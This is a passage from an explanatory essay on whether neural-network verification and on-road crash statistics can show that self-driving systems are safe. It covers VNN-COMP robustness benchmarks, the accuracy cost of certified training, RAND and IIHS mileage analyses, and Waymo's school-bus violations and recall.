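Some researchers have responded by describing realistic changes to an image instead of independent changes to each pixel. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator network draws a vehicle on the road ahead, given the vehicle's distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as a single network, so it has to cover ranges of only five numbers instead of thousands of pixel values. The specification is also easy to write, because the estimated distance should be close to the distance given to the generator.

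The best tools decided 20 of the 21 properties in this benchmark, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. But a counterexample doesn't show whether the second network misjudged the distance or the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place. A proof also depends on the generator, which may never draw the scenes that cause trouble on real roads. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which uses learned specifications for realistic changes to images, acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the quality of the network in the specification.

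Another benchmark calculates how an indoor scene changes when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, disproved six and left one undecided. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

One benchmark comes closer to a pedestrian detector. It uses a reduced version of the YOLO object detector on 52-by-52-pixel images. Under every permitted change to the image, at least one of the detector's boxes must still identify the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This property is more useful than keeping the same class for the whole image, but it covers only small changes around sample images and doesn't limit how many false objects the detector reports.

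### Whether the violations matter

When a verifier finds a counterexample to local robustness, the network may not have made a real mistake. A few changed pixels can make a handwritten 0 look like a 6, so "6" may be a reasonable answer. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues investigated how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, then manually checked the counterexamples for one digit classifier and one photograph classifier.

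For digits, the reported counts imply that 79 of 695 counterexamples (11%) were not real mistakes, slightly less than the stated 12.9%. For photographs, it was 35 of 615 (6%). The great majority were therefore pictures that the network misclassified but a person would still classify correctly.

They also tried a more lenient specification. Nine other classifiers labeled each original digit, and any label chosen by at least three of them counted as acceptable. The verifier then had to find a change that led to any other label. This reduced the share of unreasonable counterexamples to 3.2%. But for the digit network they had checked by hand, the number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993, so the strict specification was not the main reason the network failed.

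A more serious objection is that such changes may rarely occur. Marzari and colleagues point out that a single bad input makes a whole region fail formal verification, whether that input is an isolated point or part of a large unsafe area. Camera noise is very unlikely to reproduce the one pattern that a verifier finds after an extensive search. Robey and colleagues' results support this objection, since their ordinary classifier classified most images correctly under random disturbances but almost none under deliberate attacks. To complement proofs, Marzari and colleagues propose bounds that hold with a stated confidence of at least 99%.

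The objection is weaker if someone may deliberately tamper with the input, because an attacker would search for the worst change. It is also weaker for control networks, because their inputs are a few physical quantities and a vehicle can remain in a small unsafe region for many steps in a row. For a camera in ordinary weather, a proof against arbitrary pixel changes is probably stricter than necessary but also far too narrow, since it excludes rain, glare and a different viewpoint.

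### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Certified training makes proofs about a network easier. The training program calculates bounds on the network's output over all permitted changes to an input and penalises bounds that allow a wrong answer. The network must therefore react weakly to small details, some of which would have helped it classify ordinary images.

Ladner and colleagues give current figures for six image classifiers. Four use CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and two use TinyImageNet, which has 200. The permitted change is again on a scale of 0 to 255.

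| Images | Permitted change | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct under every permitted change | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
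| TinyImageNet | 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Robey and colleagues' ordinary classifier was right on 94.4% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images. The provably robust networks scored about 10 percentage points lower for a permitted change of 2 and 37 lower for a change of 8, though some of that gap is due to differences in network design. Robey and colleagues' best adversarially trained network, which was trained to resist attacks of size 8 but has no proof of robustness, was right on 84.8%. Most of the loss at that size therefore seems to come from making robustness provable.

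This loss of accuracy is hard to justify for a safety-critical detector. A classifier that is wrong on 43% of unchanged images is dangerous even if its correct answers are stable. A narrower specification, such as a limited range of brightness, might reduce accuracy less.

The undecided cases also make networks difficult to compare. With a permitted change of 2 and up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier proved 66.0% of images safe for the standard network and 60.3% for the wide one. If every undecided image were safe, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, even though the verifier proved fewer images safe for it.

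Verification checks the worst case over small changes to each test image, but the share of images proved correct is an average over the test set. If a network is proved correct on 66% of images, the other 34% include wrong answers, known counterexamples and undecided cases, so no worst-case limit on error holds for the network as a whole.

### What a convincing proof would cover

A convincing proof for a pedestrian detector would start from hazards rather than pixels. It might show that the detector places every pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position at any distance from 5 to 50 metres, in clothing of any colour and in rain up to a stated intensity. The verifier would need an image generator or a physical model of the camera that covers these conditions. Engineers would also have to show how far the simulated images can differ from real ones and include that difference in the proof.

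Researchers now have better ways to write such requirements. In 2026 the competition introduced a new version of its specification language, which can describe properties that involve several networks or nonlinear calculations. Most tools could handle most of the benchmarks written in it.

The proof would also have to cover the network that runs in the car, at its full image size. The VGG-16 results show that a network with 138 million parameters can sometimes be verified, but they cover only small changes to single images. A range of distances and weather would change nearly every pixel at once, so many more neurons could take a wide range of values. Bosman and colleagues note that current verifiers do not scale to the largest networks, which have billions of parameters.

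## Can a good average show that a system is safe?

If engineers can't prove a limit on a driving network's errors, they can still measure its average error rate by putting it on the road, counting what goes wrong and dividing by the distance driven. Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for such averages to be meaningful evidence. Waymo, which runs the largest US fleet, has far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but its cars have also repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

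### Three divided by the rate

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The chance of driving $t$ miles without one is $e^{-rt}$. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out a rate of $r$ at 95% confidence if a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

$$e^{-rt} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

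Showing that a car fails less than once in 1,000 miles therefore takes about 3,000 miles without a failure. If the car fails once during the test, it takes about 4,700 miles. Two failures raise that to 6,300 miles, and three raise it to 7,800.

Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, those would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

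For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, $3/r$ is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument. It also argues that designers can't avoid the long test by running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because nobody can establish that the programs fail independently, to the degree required, without an equally long test.

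Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, should put the chance of surviving another $t$ hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Other evidence, such as a careful design process, can improve those odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could make up for a gap of several orders of magnitude.

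### What larger fleets have changed

The 100-car fleet that Kalra and Paddock assumed is out of date. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In the four cities that its previous total covered, the fleet added about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 18 months, and 8.8 billion would take about 48 years.

The fleet has driven far too little to show that it meets aviation's target. At an average speed of 20 miles an hour, which is only a guess, it has driven for about 14 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, its record would only show that the failure rate is below one per 4.5 million hours, a limit over 200 times the target rate.

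The bigger difficulty is that the software changes. $3/r$ assumes one system with one failure rate, whereas Waymo's total pools many releases. Waymo defends pooling by saying that splitting the miles would leave too few for statistical comparisons, and notes that researchers evaluate other safety technology in the same way. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety so far. But the release that later led to the school-bus recall was in wide use for only about two months. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* puts the fleet's driving at roughly two million miles a week, which comes to some 16 million miles with that release. No release stays on the road long enough for its own miles to show that its rate of deaths is low.

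### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

Large differences in common kinds of crash show up much sooner than small differences in deaths. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

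Most of their work went into deciding what counts as a crash. Federal rules at the time made operators of driverless cars report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from all operators and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736 with a usable description, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it, and two of the three had to agree. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

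| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference is 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Austin's result is of little use, because two crashes are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower, so the overall difference is not due to Waymo driving more in the safer cities.

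The weak point is the researchers' judgement, since they rejected 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. Counting all 372 would put Waymo at 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. However, the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308, or 45%. When they checked their decisions against the records, they found signs of police involvement in 16% of the incidents they had rejected, across all companies. Restoring 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate. The researchers also counted every "maybe" against Waymo, and these made up 39 of the 64 crashes they counted.

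Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, but that figure is based on only two crashes. They were rear-ended 40% less often, though with 13 cases this could still be chance. Three crashes involved cyclists, a slightly higher rate per mile than for human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

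Teoh and colleagues list several other limits. The human figures cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo didn't operate, but exclude motorways. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the researchers say that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". No other company publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. Cruise, which has since closed, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard, but nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate per mile.

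IIHS president David Harkey concludes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale. He adds that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Waymo's own figures and the question of deaths

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

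These comparisons depend heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo puts human drivers' injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. That allowance accounts for nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it leaves a factor of about 3.6. The remaining gap is probably due to different input distributions, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, whereas the institute's figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's choice seems fairer to its cars, and the institute's 35% for San Francisco may well be too low, but both crash rates are legitimate averages over human driving in "San Francisco".

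Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It said the same six months earlier, when its total was 170.7 million miles (Waymo). For a rough check, the human data in the institute's study include 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 such crashes on average over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in the study. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

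At that human rate, the distance needed to show a lower one depends on how many fatal crashes the fleet has had:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

With 271 million miles, Waymo could show a lower death rate than human drivers only if it had been in no more than one fatal crash. Its published percentages imply three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. Any number of those three could have been fatal, and Waymo leaves out crashes whose severity it can't yet confirm from a police report. The record therefore supports a strong claim about serious harm in general, but not yet about deaths. Waymo argues that its cars should still prevent many deaths because they don't speed or drive drunk, which is plausible but based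 on the cars' design rather than their crash record.

### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers must stop and stay stopped. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports of a single incident in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and drove past the stop arm. NHTSA reasoned that the fleet had probably done this before because it had driven so many miles.

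In November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district reported 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one case the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

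Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to declare a defect. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles and listed the defect as present in 100% of them.

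The incidents continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, according to Education Week (2026). In a document from the Oregon Legislature, a school transport official described lending Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in a parking lot, after which there were two or three more violations.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other passenger vehicles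 passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is a review of whether a recall worked. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

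The finding that most incidents came after the update does not show whether they became less frequent, because NHTSA keeps the total confidential and the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the following 36 weeks of school, most would have come after the update even though the weekly number had fallen by more than 60%. The finding does show that the update did not end the problem.

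### How a mean hides a rare situation

None of these incidents affects Waymo's crash rate, since a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone has a loss of zero. Even counting each one as a crash would barely change the rate. Austin's 23 incidents, spread over the 170.7 million miles the fleet had driven by the end of 2025, come to 0.13 per million miles. Adding that to the institute's rate of 1.28 gives 1.41, which is still 65% below the human rate.

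Any mean over all driving has this property. Divide the driving into situations $g$, and let $w_g$ be the share of each and $r_g$ the failure rate within it. The overall rate is

$$\bar r = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Suppose a self-driving car encounters a stopped school bus in one of every 100,000 situations and fails in 5% of those, but fails in only one in 10,000 of the others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.01005%. Making the car perfect around school buses would lower that rate to 0.01000%, a change that no ordinary test would detect.

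The worst-group rate replaces the sum with a maximum:

$$r_{\text{worst}} = \max_g\, r_g$$

In the example, the worst-group rate is 5%, and the fix would reduce it to 0.01%. This rate gives rare groups the same weight as common ones, but it is still an average within each group, so it is much weaker than a bound on every input.

A mean does limit the rate in each group, but only to

$$r_g \le \frac{\bar r}{w_g}$$

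For the school buses, that limit is 0.0001 divided by 0.00001, or 1,000%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. The mean alone would guarantee an error rate of at most 1% around school buses only if it were no higher than one in ten million.

Testing a group separately can be quick. By the $3/r$ rule, 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no violation would show that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000. Education Week reports that Waymo handles thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so the fleet could finish such a test on a new release within weeks. A similar test for deaths would take many years.

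The figures also give a rough violation rate for autumn 2025. If "thousands" means 3,000 encounters a week, Austin's 1.5 violations a week come to one in 2,000 encounters across the fleet. But Austin had only about 6% of the fleet's miles. If it had the same share of the encounters, the cars there passed about one stopped bus in 125. The fleet-wide rate is itself an average over cities, and it makes Austin's rate look 16 times lower than it was.

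Worst-group rates have two drawbacks. With many groups, some will look bad by chance or lack enough data. Making the same claim about 100 groups with 95% joint confidence requires $7.6/r$ clean encounters per group instead of $3/r$. The more serious drawback is that someone has to think of each group. The sample specification by Kuwajima and colleagues separates rainy nights from fine days, as any engineer would, but before September 2025 few would have listed "stopped for a school bus that the software predicts will move".

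### Isolated incidents or a defect

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state highway safety offices, says that people should judge driverless cars by data over millions of miles, not by isolated incidents. Waymo made a similar argument when asked to comment on the school-bus investigation, citing a fivefold reduction in injury crashes and twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

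The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. There is a good argument for refusing, because replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers could cause more injuries. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's Austin fleet drove about 400,000 miles a week. If a fifth of those miles fell in the hours concerned and human drivers had taken over all of them, there would have been about one more injury crash every five weeks based on Waymo's figures, or one every three months based on the institute's lower rate for human drivers in Austin. Those injuries would matter as much as a child's injury beside a bus, even though they wouldn't make the news. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, as the five other vehicles did on 12 January.

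NHTSA's recall process, however, concerns particular faults that put people at risk, and a good record elsewhere doesn't cancel them. A car maker must replace bad brake hoses even if its airbags save lives. This standard seems especially right for software. When a human driver wrongly passes a bus, the mistake is mostly evidence about that driver, but a fault in a software release is in every car that runs it, and any of those cars will repeat the mistake whenever the conditions recur. One incident is therefore evidence about thousands of cars. It also usually has a cause that engineers can find and remove, so they can fix the fault without giving up the 68%.

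Waymo's conduct, unlike its press statements, comes close to the regulators' view. It filed the recall although nobody had been hurt, and NPR quotes the company's safety chief as saying that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". To establish that its cars are safe enough, Waymo prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, before each release. It uses crash statistics as a check afterwards and says they are not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough.

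The averages are good evidence for letting such a fleet operate in the cities where Waymo has driven most, but poor evidence that fixing any given fault can wait or that the next release will be as good. It is also unclear whether the software was the main thing to fix after the 12 January incident.

### Counting encounters

The missing number is how often the cars encounter each situation. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. In that separate investigation, NHTSA asked how often each car had driven through a school zone, according to the request reproduced in Waymo's reply. With such counts for each software release, anyone could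 calculate whether the November update reduced the rate of violations and by how much.

The same count for human drivers would show whether Waymo's rate is unusual. Waymo's safety board looked at human passing rates before it decided on the recall, so estimates exist. Cameras on Austin's buses already film every vehicle that passes illegally. If the district also counted the vehicles that stopped, it could compare Waymo's rate with the human rate on the same streets at the same times of day, without the adjustments that make the San Francisco benchmarks differ fivefold.

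For crashes in general, Teoh and colleagues want operators to report their miles by month and location, and separately for driving with and without a human supervisor. They read the descriptions of nearly 1,000 incidents and warn that reading each one can't continue as fleets grow. Their proposal would give every company a crash rate, but it wouldn't show how many of the miles involved a school bus, a cyclist or a rainy night. The cars record their surroundings, so operators could count many of these situations automatically. Regulators would have to decide which ones to ask for and add to the list each time an incident involves a situation nobody had thought to count.
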